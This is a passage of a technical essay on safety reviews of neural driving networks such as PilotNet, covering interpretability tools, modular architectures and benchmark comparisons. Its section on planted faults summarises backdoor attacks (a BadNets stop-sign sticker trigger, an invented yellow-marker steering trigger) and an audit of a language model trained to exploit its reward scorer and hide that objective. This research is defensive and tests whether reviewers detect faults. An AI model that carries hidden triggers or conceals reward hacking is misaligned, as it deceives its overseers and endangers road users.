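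Salay and Czarnecki propose that reviewers check four aspects of the training procedure: differences between the training and operating environments, changes in the environment over time, how the training error represents safety, and protection against overfitting. A network overfits when it learns accidental details of its training data.

The third check reveals a problem with PilotNet, which is trained to minimise the average squared steering error. Suppose one network is wrong by 0.1 units in every frame, and another is perfect in 99% of frames but wrong by a full unit in the other 1%. Both have an average squared error of 0.01, so they score equally well in training. The first might drift slightly in its lane, while the second might leave the road if its bad frames come in a row. An error towards oncoming traffic also counts the same as an equally large one towards an empty hard shoulder.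 A reviewer can reject this error measure, or at least ask for a justification.

A good configuration does not guarantee a good network, since two training runs with the same settings can produce different results. Reviewers can ask the developer to repeat the training run, but they can't approve the weights based on the settings alone.

### Step 3: the data specification

Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers write requirements for the data and verify the data against them. The data should cover the whole range of inputs, with more examples where an error would be more dangerous. They suggest using methods from black-box testing, such as dividing the inputs into classes and checking each combination.

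NVIDIA's engineers recorded PilotNet's data in clear, cloudy, foggy, snowy and rainy weather, by day and night. The roads included motorways, two-lane roads, residential streets, tunnels and unpaved roads. Weather, time of day and road type together give 50 combinations, some of which hardly matter, such as snow in a tunnel. If the 72 hours of data were spread evenly, each combination would get less than an hour and a half. The real distribution was surely uneven, so a reviewer should ask for the hours in each combination and reject a specification that only lists the conditions.

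A reviewer can also reject data from the wrong vehicle. Participants in the Swedish workshops discussed whether developers could reuse images from a car to train a network for a truck, whose camera sits higher. For PilotNet, the higher camera would change where the lane markings appear in the image, and therefore which steering command fits them.

Accidental patterns in the data are harder to find. Suppose the drivers usually drove a test route in the same direction at the same time of day. The direction of the car's shadow would indicate which way the car was heading, and so which bend came next. A network could learn to steer partly by the shadow and do well on test data from the same route. A reviewer who thinks of shadows can check for this, but no review of the data can rule out every such pattern or show which ones the network learned.

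### Step 4: the internal features

At this step, reviewers look at what the trained network responds to. Salay and Czarnecki propose that every feature a model uses should be causally related to its output. Their example of a bad feature is average image brightness in a pedestrian detector, which might correlate with pedestrians in the training data but has nothing to do with whether one is there. They also want developers to check why the network passed or failed each test, because a test passed for the wrong reason is misleading.

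They argue that reviewers can do some of this without a full specification, since anyone can recognise a pedestrian and notice bad logic in a pedestrian classifier. Similarly, any driver knows that the shadow of a car should not determine how it steers.

PilotNet is small enough for a reviewer to make a first pass over the whole network. It has 396 distinct filters and hidden neurons, so looking at each for 15 minutes would take 99 hours. The same review would be infeasible for a model with billions of parameters.

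A reviewer can reject the network given evidence that a feature responds to something irrelevant and also changes the steering. To test the shadow's effect, the team could remove or rotate it in a set of images and measure the change in the steering command. If the command changes enough to move the car out of its lane, the finding is as well supported as one about ordinary code. But failing to find bad features doesn't show that there are none, because reviewers may have misread a filter or missed an effect that appears only when several filters respond together.

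Reviewers should be careful with verbal explanations of a network's decisions. Salay and Czarnecki distinguish introspective explanations, which describe the model's actual reasoning, from justifications, which describe how a person might defend the same decision. They accept only introspective explanations as a basis for assurance. Some recent driving models, including Alpamayo 1, produce a written explanation with the planned path. Reviewers should treat this text as a justification unless there is evidence that it reflects the computation that chose the path.

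### Step 5: recorded findings

Eclipse S-CORE's *Review and Inspection Concept* has sensible rules for recording an inspection. The safety manager starts the inspection of any element with an ASIL. Reviewers mark each item as pass or fail and link each failure to a ticket for the correction. Authors cannot approve their own work, and a single reviewer can block it by requesting changes. If the participants can't agree, the safety manager moderates. Reviewers also comment on the items that pass, so that they can explain what they considered if a problem turns up after release.

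Developers should add a third verdict for neural networks, "cannot judge", so that a reviewer who doesn't know whether the fifth convolutional layer is correct doesn't have to choose between pass and fail. Developers can also use these verdicts to list where other evidence, such as driving tests or a monitor, has to make up for the missing review.

In the Eclipse S-CORE process, an element loses its inspected status after any change. The team must therefore inspect PilotNet again after every retraining, but doesn't have to repeat the whole inspection. Findings about the layer graph still hold if the layers are the same, and findings about the old data still hold if the developer only added new data. The team must review the internal features again, because all the weights may have changed.

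### Attribution maps

The first four steps can find real defects, but of these only the fourth depends much on seeing inside the network. It requires tools for interpreting the network. The most common is the attribution map, which highlights the parts of an input that most affected the output.

NVIDIA's engineers made such maps for PilotNet in the 2017 paper by Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues. They averaged the feature maps in each convolutional layer to get one map per layer. Starting from the deepest layer, they enlarged its map to the size of the previous layer's map, multiplied the two, and repeated this until they reached the image. The final map is bright where every layer was active. These maps highlighted lane markings, road edges and other cars, and also things programmers might not have thought of, such as roadside bushes.

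To test the maps, they shifted the highlighted regions sideways in the image and measured the change in steering. The change was nearly as large as when they shifted the whole image, and much larger than when they shifted only the background. This is good evidence that PilotNet steers mainly by the highlighted objects in the images they tested.

However, the maps depend only on the convolutional layers, not on the 120,871 parameters of the fully connected layers. If an engineer reversed the sign of the 11 parameters in the output layer, the car would steer left on right-hand bends, but the maps would not change. The shifting test would reveal the error because it measures the steering.

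Some other attribution methods have a similar weakness. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones. A saliency map that explains what a network has learned should then change completely. Some methods passed this test, but others produced almost the same maps as before, which looked much like the output of a simple edge detector. A reviewer should repeat this check on any method before relying on it.

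### Circuit tracing

An attribution map shows where a network responds but not what it computes. Circuit tracing follows the computation from one internal feature to the next. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) gives an example from the image classifier InceptionV1, in which one neuron detects cars by combining earlier neurons for windows, car bodies and wheels. Its weights favour windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. This resembles a design that a reviewer could discuss, and it suggests testing the network on an overturned car.

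A follow-up, *Curve Circuits* (2021), explains how the same network detects curves. The circuit has more than 50,000 parameters, but the researchers could describe its algorithm in a few sentences and build a working version by hand. PilotNet has only about five times as many parameters in total, so a similar study of its convolutional layers seems feasible. It would be a research project, though, and some parts might not have such a simple explanation.

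For one image, an engineer can trace PilotNet's output exactly. The output is a bias plus ten products, each a value from the last hidden layer multiplied by its weight. The engineer can break down each of those ten values in the same way. If the network uses ReLUs, every step is a simple sum once the engineer knows which ReLUs are active. But there are 1,152 × 100 × 50 × 10 = 57.6 million routes from the last convolutional layer to the output, so the engineer has to keep only the largest products at each step and check that they still give roughly the right answer.

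Circuit tracing is most developed for language models. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a second network to imitate parts of a model using features that are easier to interpret. They graphed how these features affect each other for one prompt, removed the weak links, and tested the graph by changing features in the original model. When they replaced those parts of a small model with the second network, the best version predicted the same next word as the original about half the time.

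The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Tracing each prompt took a few hours, even when it was only tens of words long. PilotNet processes 108,000 images in an hour of driving, so reviewers could trace only a tiny sample. Tracing is therefore more useful for explaining a known failure than for showing that there are no others. Reviewers should choose images where a mistake would be dangerous or where the network has already made one.

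### Tests with planted faults

The best way to test whether these tools reveal defects is to plant a fault and see whether people find it. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted one in a traffic sign detector by adding stop signs with a small sticker to the training data and labelling them as speed limits. The network misread most stop signs with the sticker but performed about as well as before on ordinary signs, so a normal test set would not have revealed the fault. Some neurons in the last convolutional layer responded specifically to the sticker, but a reviewer would not have the researchers' advantage of knowing what to look for.

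In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test by planting 12 faults in an image classifier. One fault made the network label images containing a fork as a cicada. They tried 16 attribution methods, which often failed to highlight the trigger even in images that contained it. They also tested tools that generate images to activate the network, then asked people to pick the trigger from eight options. With the best single tool, people were right about half of the time, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing, but someone reviewing a real network would not have a list of options to choose from.

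In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on false cues, then tested whether explanation methods revealed them. The methods worked poorly when the user didn't know the cue in advance, especially if it was hard to see, such as a slight background blur. Attribution maps also sometimes suggested that a network relied on a false cue when it did not, so an inspection can raise false alarms as well as miss faults.

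The most encouraging result comes from a language model study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing this. The three teams with access to the weights and training data discovered the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. Because the fourth team lacked both, the exercise does not show how much examining the weights contributed. Some of the successful teams' best evidence came from searching the training data, so car developers should give inspectors the data as well as the network.

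None of these tests used a network that steers a car, so their success rates may not apply to PilotNet. A developer can measure the rate for PilotNet by training several copies and planting faults in some of them. For example, the developer could add a yellow marker to a few roadside posts in the training images and shift the steering target to the left whenever the marker appears. Reviewers who don't know which copies are faulty would then inspect them all. If there are ten faulty copies and the reviewers find the fault in every one, the developer can be 95% confident that they would find at least 74% of faults of that kind (since $0.74^{10}\approx 0.05$). The clean copies would show how often the reviewers raise false alarms. Each faulty copy should contain a different fault, because reviewers who have found a yellow marker in one copy will look for it in the others.

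## Building the driving function from several networks with defined interfaces

An inspector of PilotNet has to mark many items "cannot judge" because nobody specified what its inner layers should compute. The most direct remedy is to specify this before training. Engineers divide driving into jobs, such as finding the lane, predicting how other cars will move and choosing a path. They build a separate network or program for each job and connect them with data that people can read, such as object lists, lane positions and planned paths.

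### PilotNet as three modules

Lane following divides fairly naturally into three modules:

| Module | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Lane detection (a neural network) | Camera image | For each of two lane markings, its sideways position 10, 20 and 30 metres ahead, and a confidence (8 numbers) |
| Path choice (a small network or ordinary code) | Those 8 numbers | Distance and sideways position of a target point (2 numbers) |
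| Steering control (ordinary code) | Those 2 numbers | Inverse of the turning radius (1 number) |

The steering module can be a single formula. If the target point is $L$ metres away and $y$ metres to the left of the car's heading, the arc that takes the car there has

$$\frac{1}{r}=\frac{2y}{L^2},$$

where $r$ is the turning radius. This is the same quantity that PilotNet outputs. Suppose that, 20 metres ahead, the left marking is 2.3 metres to the left and the right marking is 1.3 metres to the right. The middle of the lane is then 0.5 metres to the left, so $1/r = 2\cdot0.5/400 = 0.0025$ per metre, which is a turning radius of 400 metres.

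Engineers can now work out how accurate the lane detection has to be. An error of 0.1 metres at that distance changes $1/r$ by 0.0005 per metre. At 30 metres per second, this causes a sideways acceleration of 0.45 m/s², which moves the car about 0.2 metres off course if the error lasts one second. If that is too much, they can tighten the requirement on lane detection. They can't do the same calculation for PilotNet's inner layers.

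Testing also becomes easier. If someone reverses the sign of the steering angle, one test of the steering module with a target point on the left reveals the error.

| Principle in Table 3 | PilotNet | Three modules |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical structure | One unit | Three components, each with its own requirements |
| Restricted size | 252,219 parameters | Two modules are short enough to read, but the lane detector may be as large as PilotNet |
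| Restricted interfaces | No designed interfaces inside | 8 numbers, then 2 |
| Strong cohesion | One unit finds the road and steers | One job per module |
| Loose coupling | No part is replaceable | Engineers can replace any module with another that meets the same specification |

The lane detector is still a monolithic network, so reviewing its weights poses the same problems as reviewing PilotNet's. Unlike with PilotNet, though, people can check its output against the image.

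The new design also has disadvantages. PilotNet learned from recorded steering angles, which needed no manual labeling, but someone has to label the lane markings for the lane detector. PilotNet also drove on residential streets and unpaved roads, where it could use road edges, parked cars and bushes. The eight numbers cannot represent any of these, so engineers would have to enlarge the interface to include the edges of the drivable area and a list of obstacles.

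### Three designs that look alike on a diagram

Many driving networks have boxes labelled "perception", "prediction" and "planning" in their diagrams. Whether the design follows the principles in Table 3 depends on how developers trained these parts and what passes between them in the car.

| Design | What shapes the perception part during training | What the planner uses in the car |
|---|---|---|
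| Separately trained modules | Its own labels | Readable outputs |
| Jointly trained modules with readable intermediate outputs | Its own labels and the planning error | Readable outputs, sometimes alongside hidden features |
| Single network with optional readable outputs | Its own labels and the planning error | Hidden features only |

Separately trained modules fit ISO 26262 best. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz et al., 2026) describes a modular architecture as the predominant approach today, with more and more AI inside the modules. It points out that fixed interfaces let engineers assure each module independently and update one without assuring the whole system again, as long as the updated module meets its specification. The developer should still repeat some integration tests, because a new lane detector might meet the same 95% requirement as the old one but make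 its mistakes in consecutive frames.

UniAD, a research network from 2023, is close to the jointly trained design. It has modules for tracking, mapping, motion prediction and occupancy (which areas other vehicles will fill). *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) describes the interfaces between them as "task queries", which are lists of learned numbers that people can't read directly. The modules also produce readable boxes and maps, but UniAD's learned planner mostly uses the task queries. A final step then moves the planned path away from areas that the network expects to be occupied, so one readable output does affect the plan.

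*PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024) describes a single network with optional readable outputs. Its mapping, motion prediction, occupancy and planning parts are trained side by side on one shared set of features that represent the road from above. After training, the planner does not need the other three parts, so engineers can switch them off to save computing time.

Company researchers have published examples at both ends of this range. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016), a paper from the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, describes a modular highway system. One module detects vehicles by camera, another detects them by radar, and a third combines the two. Other modules detect lanes and make decisions such as following the car in front, and a low-level controller steers and accelerates. Each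 module may be learned or hand-written, whichever works better. PARA-Drive comes from NVIDIA's research group. Waymo's research model EMMA goes further towards a single network, writing out planned paths, objects and road layouts as text in response to different prompts (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*). These are research designs and do not necessarily describe the software in any company's cars.

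### How joint training restores coupling

Modules with a defined interface that limits what data passes between them in the car can still affect each other during training. If developers train perception and planning together, the planning error also changes the perception network, which can learn to compensate for the planner's weaknesses.

Suppose the drivers who recorded the training data tended to keep 0.2 metres to the left of the lane's centre, while the path module always aims for the centre. If the lane detector reports the centre $a$ metres too far to the left, the car's path is wrong by $a-0.2$ compared with the human drivers. Joint training might minimise

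$$(a-0.2)^2+\lambda a^2,$$

where the second term penalises errors against the lane labels and $\lambda$ is the weight that developers give it. The minimum is at $a=0.2/(1+\lambda)$. With equal weights ($\lambda=1$), the detector learns to report the lane 0.1 metres too far to the left. With no lane labels at all, the error is the full 0.2 metres.

The output still looks like a lane position, and the car drives more like the human drivers, but the number now partly describes a driving habit. If another team uses it for a lane-departure warning, the warning will be off by 0.1 metres. If engineers replace the path module with one that keeps left by 0.2 metres, the car will end up 0.3 metres from the centre. This is coupling as Table 3 uses the term, although the interface is still a short list of readable numbers.

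Guan and colleagues warn that a system can look modular while planning errors still shape its perception, but they do not measure this effect. Developers can measure it by comparing the intermediate outputs with labels before and after joint training, checking for consistent shifts as well as changes in average accuracy. They should also connect the perception modules to a planner that was not involved in that training.

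Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, ran essentially this second test on UniAD. Look froze the network and replaced its learned planner with each of sixteen conventional ones in turn. These planners used only UniAD's detected objects, forecasts, occupancy predictions and road masks, along with the car's own motion and a navigation command. Nine of the sixteen drove better than the original planner. Joint training had therefore not made UniAD's outputs useless to other planners, probably because its developers also trained each output on labels. The result doesn't rule out small shifts like the one in the example.

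Developers can keep the planner from influencing the perception features by training perception first and freezing it before they train the planner. The system can still drive well. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) froze the shared perception features in most of their experiments because it sped up training. In one set of experiments with frozen features, their best configuration scored 82.6 out of 100 in a driving simulator, compared with 45.8 for UniAD on the same test. However, freezing the features did not make them readable.

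### Readable outputs that the planner ignores

PARA-Drive's display may show a pedestrian in the correct place even if the plan doesn't take the pedestrian into account. The planner never receives the display, so switching it off or deleting the pedestrian from it would leave the planned path unchanged. The display is some evidence that the shared features contain information about the pedestrian, but it is no evidence that the planner uses that information.

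In one of Look's test scenarios, UniAD detected a stationary car 20 metres ahead, but its own planner kept driving and hit the car after four seconds. The best conventional planner used the same detection and passed the car on the left. A reviewer who checked only UniAD's object list would have found nothing wrong.

There are other signs that UniAD's planner makes limited use of perception. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, remark in passing that the network handles perception and prediction well but its planning head makes little use of the results. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) cites earlier work in which removing the perception input left the usual scores on recorded drives almost unchanged. Planners could score well by continuing the car's current motion.

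An assessor can check a claimed interface by editing the data that passes through it. If engineers delete a standing car from the object list and the plan doesn't change, the list is not an interface to the planner, even if the diagram shows it as one. The plan has to change if the planner is a conventional one that receives no other information about obstacles.

Training with optional outputs can still improve a network. When Weng and colleagues trained the network without the occupancy task, the planner's collision rate rose from 0.20% to 0.64%. Without the mapping task, collisions did not increase, but the share of planned points in the wrong lane rose from 1.2% to 3.0%. Developers may therefore have good reason to include these outputs, but should describe them as a training aid and not claim credit for them as components.

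### The argument that end-to-end training needs more data

Salay and colleagues take their warning that end-to-end systems can need exponentially more data from Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, whose argument starts with testing. If a system fails on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, testers see about one failure per $1/\varepsilon$ examples. With far fewer examples, they can't tell an acceptable system from one that fails twice as often. A car fleet needs a tiny $\varepsilon$, so testing the whole system takes an enormous number of examples, and training it probably takes even more.

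A modular system can do better if an accident requires several things to go wrong together. Suppose the car hits a vehicle only if the camera module misses it, the radar module misses it, and the vehicle is in a dangerous position. Call these events $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$. If they are nearly independent, so that earlier events raise the probability of each one by at most a factor $c$, then for $T$ events

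$$P(\text{accident})\le c^T\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(z_t).$$

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give an example with three events, each with a probability of about one in a million, and $c=1.1$, which makes the bound about $1.3\times10^{-18}$. Testers can check each event separately. By the paper's formula, about 16 million random examples with no failures are enough to put all three probabilities below one in a million with 95% confidence. Observing the whole system until it failed once would take nearly $10^{18}$ examples. The advantage grows exponentially with the number of independent events because each one multiplies the bound by another small number.

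The paper then combines several such functions, for example one that avoids vehicles and one that avoids pedestrians. If $g_j$ is a failure of function $j$, and all the functions work at the same time at least half of the time, then

$$P(\text{system fails})\le 2\sum_j P(g_j)+P(\text{system fails}\mid\text{all functions work}).$$

The paper assumes that the last term is close to zero and gives a sudden tyre explosion as an example of what it covers. But the term also covers every hazard for which the designers forgot to include a function, such as a fallen tree if the modules only detect vehicles and pedestrians. For a car on open roads, this term could easily be larger than all the others.

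Near-independence is an even stronger assumption. Heavy rain can affect a camera and a radar at the same time. Suppose each sensor misses one vehicle in a million, but the radar also misses a tenth of the vehicles that the camera misses. The probability that both miss is then one in ten million, instead of the one in a trillion expected if the misses were independent. To check independence directly, testers would need about a trillion examples to collect about a million camera misses and see how often the radar failed too. The modular approach avoids collecting much of this data by assuming near-independence, which is very hard to test.

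The exponential gain also comes from redundancy, which a modular system doesn't necessarily have. In the three-module PilotNet, a serious error in any module can steer the car wrongly, so the failure probabilities add up instead of multiplying. If each module fails once in a million frames, the system could fail up to three times in a million. A smaller benefit remains, because a lane-detection error is only dangerous in some places. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua make a similar point about vehicles, and assume that a detector is no more likely to miss a vehicle in a dangerous position than one elsewhere. This is plausible for vehicles, since dangerous ones are close and easy to see, but less plausible for lane markings, which may be hardest to see in the sharp bends where they matter most.

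### How the data argument has fared

Later theory supports a weaker version of the claim. This theory mostly concerns models that reach an answer by applying one learned step $T$ times, such as language models that write out their reasoning. Developers can train these models on every intermediate step or only on the final answers, a choice that resembles the one between modular and end-to-end training.

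*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that, with labels for every step, the number of examples needed does not depend on $T$ for a broad class of models. With only final answers, the number grows at most in proportion to $T$. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) cites cases where it does grow that fast, and others where learning from final answers takes an impractical amount of computation although learning the steps is easy. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs an exception in the other direction, a problem in which the single step takes many examples to learn but the combined result is so simple that it takes none.

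So labelling intermediate steps can save data, but in these settings the saving grows in proportion to the number of steps, not exponentially. The required accuracy may matter more than the number of steps. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) proves an upper limit on the data that end-to-end learning needs, with an extra factor of $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. When that error is tiny, as it is in driving, end-to-end learning could need far more data, but the upper limit doesn't prove that it does. None of this theory models driving, where modules do different jobs and errors affect the car's later inputs.

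Driving experiments haven't tested the original claim either. The claim is about systems that almost never fail, but the best networks in the simulator tests below still fail on more than a quarter of short routes. Comparing networks that fail this often can't show which approach would need less data to reach one failure in a million.

### UniAD and PARA-Drive on recorded drives

Early comparisons used recorded drives. The network plans a path for the next three seconds, and testers compare it with what the human driver did. The car never follows the plan, so this is an open-loop test. Weng and colleagues found that earlier papers had calculated the scores in incompatible ways, and re-evaluated the networks under one method:

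| Network | Average distance from the human path | Collision rate | Planned points off the road | Collision rate in turns and lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.83 m | 0.40% | 0.91% | 0.15% |
| PARA-Drive | 0.56 m | 0.17% | 0.12% | 0.14% |
| AD-MLP, which has no cameras | 0.56 m | 0.20% | 1.21% | 0.94% |

PARA-Drive outperformed UniAD with fewer connections between its parts, and ran 2.77 times as fast with the optional outputs switched off. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) found that tracking, mapping, motion prediction and occupancy took 71.8% of UniAD's running time. A full cycle took 465 milliseconds, in which a car at motorway speed travels about 14 metres.

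The last row shows that these averages can be a poor measure of planning quality. AD-MLP's only input is how the car has been moving, yet its planned paths were on average as close to the human path as PARA-Drive's. It did worse in turns and lane changes, and its planned paths left the road more often.

### Closed-loop results from 2025 and 2026

In a closed-loop test, the simulated car follows the network's plan, so the network has to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes. The most widely used test for end-to-end networks is Bench2Drive, which has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one difficult situation. The driving score combines the distance completed with penalties for violations. The success rate is the share of routes that the car finishes in time without a violation. These results come from Holtz and colleagues and from Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*:

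| Network | Type | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD (2023) | Jointly trained modules, hidden features | 42.4 | 15.0% |
| UniAD (2023) | Jointly trained modules, hidden features | 45.8 | 16.4% |
| SimLingo (2025) | Vision-language model with one camera | 85.1 | 67.3% |
| CLEAR (2026) | Vision-language model with trial-and-error training in simulation | 86.8 | 69.5% |
| BevAD (2026) | Compressed hidden features | 88.1 | 72.7% |

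Progress since 2023 has been large, but the table doesn't show that end-to-end networks beat modular ones. None of these planners works only from readable outputs, and the networks differ in training data, cameras and size.

The scores should also be read with caution. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's default controller often replaces a network's steering with its own, aimed at the next point on the route. When they turned this off on a ten-route subset, UniAD's score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's hardly changed. A program that ignored all sensors and drove towards the route points at a constant speed scored 48.6 with the default controller. Longer routes are also much harder. On routes of one to two kilometres, Shi and colleagues' best network successfully completed only 25%, and UniAD none.

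Look's experiment is a better comparison of interfaces because the perception stays the same. It used HUGSIM, a simulator that recreates real recorded drives and adds other cars. The best conventional planner searched for a path the car could physically drive, then optimised its speed and steering. Look also lists published scores for fully learned networks on the same 436 scenarios:

| System | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
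|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD with its own planner | 63.2 | 33.5 | 21.7 | 9.6 | 32.0 |
| UniAD with the best conventional planner | 71.0 | 48.3 | 34.8 | 13.0 | 41.8 |
| DrivoR (learned, 2026) | 78.0 | 29.1 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 35.3 |
| WA-JEPA (learned, 2026) | 79.8 | 55.6 | 30.6 | 13.6 | 44.9 |

The modular version drove well by the standards of this test, even with a readable interface. Using perception from 2023, it came within about three points of a learned network from 2026 and beat it in the hard scenarios. The results depended heavily on the planner, though. Seven of the sixteen planners did worse than UniAD's own, and the clearest gains came from only two.

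Replacing the planner also helped to locate faults. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the conventional planner completed the route with the same perception, so the fault lay in UniAD's planning. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and Look could not determine whether perception or planning was responsible. Running the planners on the simulator's true object positions would help to determine which. A developer can't run either test on a monolithic network.

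The conventional planner had no advantage against cars that steered towards it, because UniAD did not predict the turn. It also left the route more often at junctions, where the road masks tended to miss the correct branch. Both problems came from faulty information at the interface. Look tested only one network, and the simulator does not penalise driving in the oncoming lane, which may have favoured planners that swerve around obstacles.

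### What an interface leaves out

The main argument against splitting is that a readable interface discards information. A detector that assigns a 45% probability to a pedestrian may report nothing because its threshold is 50%. The planner then treats the road as empty, while an end-to-end network could slow the car a little. Errors can also build up. If three modules in a row are each right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 97% of the time. Ten such modules are all right about 90% of the time.

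Weng and colleagues measured the information loss on recorded drives. They removed the planner's access to the shared features and gave it the motion module's output instead, either as readable boxes or as hidden numbers:

| Input to the planner, besides the navigation command | Distance from the human path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features and hidden numbers | 0.53 m | 0.13% |
| Hidden numbers only | 0.54 m | 0.14% |
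| Boxes only | 1.10 m | 0.97% |
| Nothing | 4.66 m | 5.88% |

The planner collided about seven times as often with boxes as with hidden features. Part of the difference is probably that boxes show where other road users are but not where the road goes, which the hidden features may also contain. The conventional planners in Look's experiment had road masks as well as objects, and nine of the sixteen drove better than the learned planner with hidden features. A developer should therefore check what information an interface is missing before concluding that readable interfaces don't work. For example, adding a confidence value to each object would let the planner slow down for a possible pedestrian.

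Giving the planner more information can also make it drive worse. Holtz and colleagues varied how many feature vectors their planner received from perception. Reducing them from 10,000 to 375 raised the driving score from 66.9 to 82.6, but a further cut to 240 lowered it to 66.4. They suspect that the planner with the wide interface had memorised irrelevant landmarks in the training scenes. The error on recorded drives was almost the same at 10,000 and 375, so an open-loop test would not have shown the improvement. This partly supports restricted interfaces, the third principle in Table 3, although people cannot interpret the 375 vectors.

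Prediction and planning are the hardest jobs to separate, because each depends on the other. When a car merges onto a busy motorway, a driver in the next lane may make room only if the car starts to move over. A prediction module that runs first might predict no gap, and the planner would wait indefinitely. Some researchers therefore combine the jobs. *Perception in Plan* (2025), for instance, describes a network that plans step by step and directs its perception to where the car may go.

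Developers can keep the modules separate by having the planner send a candidate path to the predictor and receive a forecast for that path. Engineers can read both messages and test the predictor on its own with recorded merges. But Ullrich and colleagues warn that assuring modules one by one has limits when they depend on each other in a circle, since every value they exchange can be acceptable while the loop as a whole malfunctions. For example, the predictor may forecast that the other driver will yield because the car is moving over, while the planner moves over because of that forecast. The developer therefore has to specify and test the two modules together as well as separately, including cases where the other driver does not yield.

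## Splitting a trained network into modules

A developer who already has a trained network that drives well may prefer to divide it rather than start again with separately designed modules. This works only if people can read the signals at the point where they cut the network and the parts still do their jobs afterwards. Some researchers look for readable signals between the layers, others extract a module for each possible output, and the most recent work splits up the weights.

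### Concept embeddings

In *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, Schwalbe and Schels (2020), who worked at the automotive supplier Continental, propose splitting a network where its intermediate output already corresponds to something people can name. For example, they suggest dividing an end-to-end driving network into a part that describes the surroundings and a part that plans the path, a division that PilotNet lacks.

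The method relies on concept embeddings. A concept embedding is a direction in a layer's output that separates inputs with a concept from inputs without it. If $h(x)$ is the list of values that a layer produces for image $x$, engineers look for a vector $w$ and a threshold $b$ such that

$$w\cdot h(x)>b$$

for images that contain the concept, but not for other images.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, which output (2, 1) and (5, 4) for two images with a "3" and (1, 3) and (4, 6) for two images without one. No threshold on either neuron alone separates the two groups, because their ranges overlap. But $w=(1,-1)$ subtracts the second output from the first, which gives 1 for both images with a "3" and −2 for both of the others, so a threshold of zero separates them.

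To find $w$ in a real network, engineers label some images, run them through the network without changing its weights, and train a linear classifier on the layer's output. They can measure how accurately the classifier detects the concept in new images. They can also calculate the derivative of the network's final output along $w$, which estimates how much the concept affects the decision.

### The six steps

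Schwalbe and Schels suggest this procedure:

1. **Find the learned concepts.** For PilotNet, these might include the left lane marking, the right road edge and a car ahead.
2. **Prune weak connections.** Engineers delete links with small weights, so that the future parts have fewer neurons and share fewer of them.
3. **Locate the sub-networks.** One sub-network turns the image into concepts, and another turns the concepts into a decision.
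4. **Split the network at the readable outputs.** These outputs become the interface.
5. **Test the result and retrain parts of it if necessary.**
6. **Assess the safety of the smaller parts.**

Engineers can repeat the procedure on each part to get smaller parts. Schwalbe and Schels expect a large benefit from this because they think the effort needed to make a safety argument grows exponentially with the size of the network.

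Step 3 may be difficult. In the clustering experiments described earlier, about two-thirds of the link strength still ran between groups after pruning removed 90% of the weights. Engineers can always split a network between two layers, but they may not find separate sub-networks within the layers.

Step 4 does not specify which values should cross the interface. PilotNet's fifth convolutional layer outputs 1,152 values. If engineers found 20 independent concept directions in it, they could pass on all 1,152 values, and the car would steer exactly as before. But 1,132 dimensions of the interface would still be unnamed, and the second part could use any of them. If the engineers passed on only the 20 concept values, people could understand the whole interface, but the second part would lose all the other information it had used. The engineers would have to retrain it, and it might drive worse.

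### The traffic-sign experiment

Schwalbe and Schels tested step 1 on a small network that sorts German traffic signs into 15 classes with 98.2% accuracy. Five of the classes are speed limits, so the network should need to tell digits apart. They looked for digits in the output of the third convolutional layer.

Earlier researchers had examined one position in the layer at a time. This didn't work for Schwalbe and Schels because each position depends on only a small patch of the image, and the lower half of a "3" looks like the lower half of a "5". They therefore used a window of 3 by 4 positions, large enough to cover the whole digit.

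They scored each embedding by intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted and true locations overlap divided by the area that either covers. A perfect score is 1. The table gives average scores over ten runs for the digit "3", for some of the training objectives they tried. Pretraining means they first trained $w$ on a balanced set of windows with and without the digit.

| Training objective for $w$ | With pretraining | Without pretraining |
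|---|---|---|
| Binary cross-entropy | 0.473 | 0.094 |
| Mean squared error | 0.423 | 0.025 |
| Weighted overlap with smoothed targets | 0.386 | 0.200 |
| The overlap score itself | 0.264 | 0.325 |

If the predicted and true areas were the same size, a score of 0.473 would mean about 64% of each lay inside the other. This is decent evidence that the layer contains information about the digit, but a poor interface for a module that has to read speed limits.

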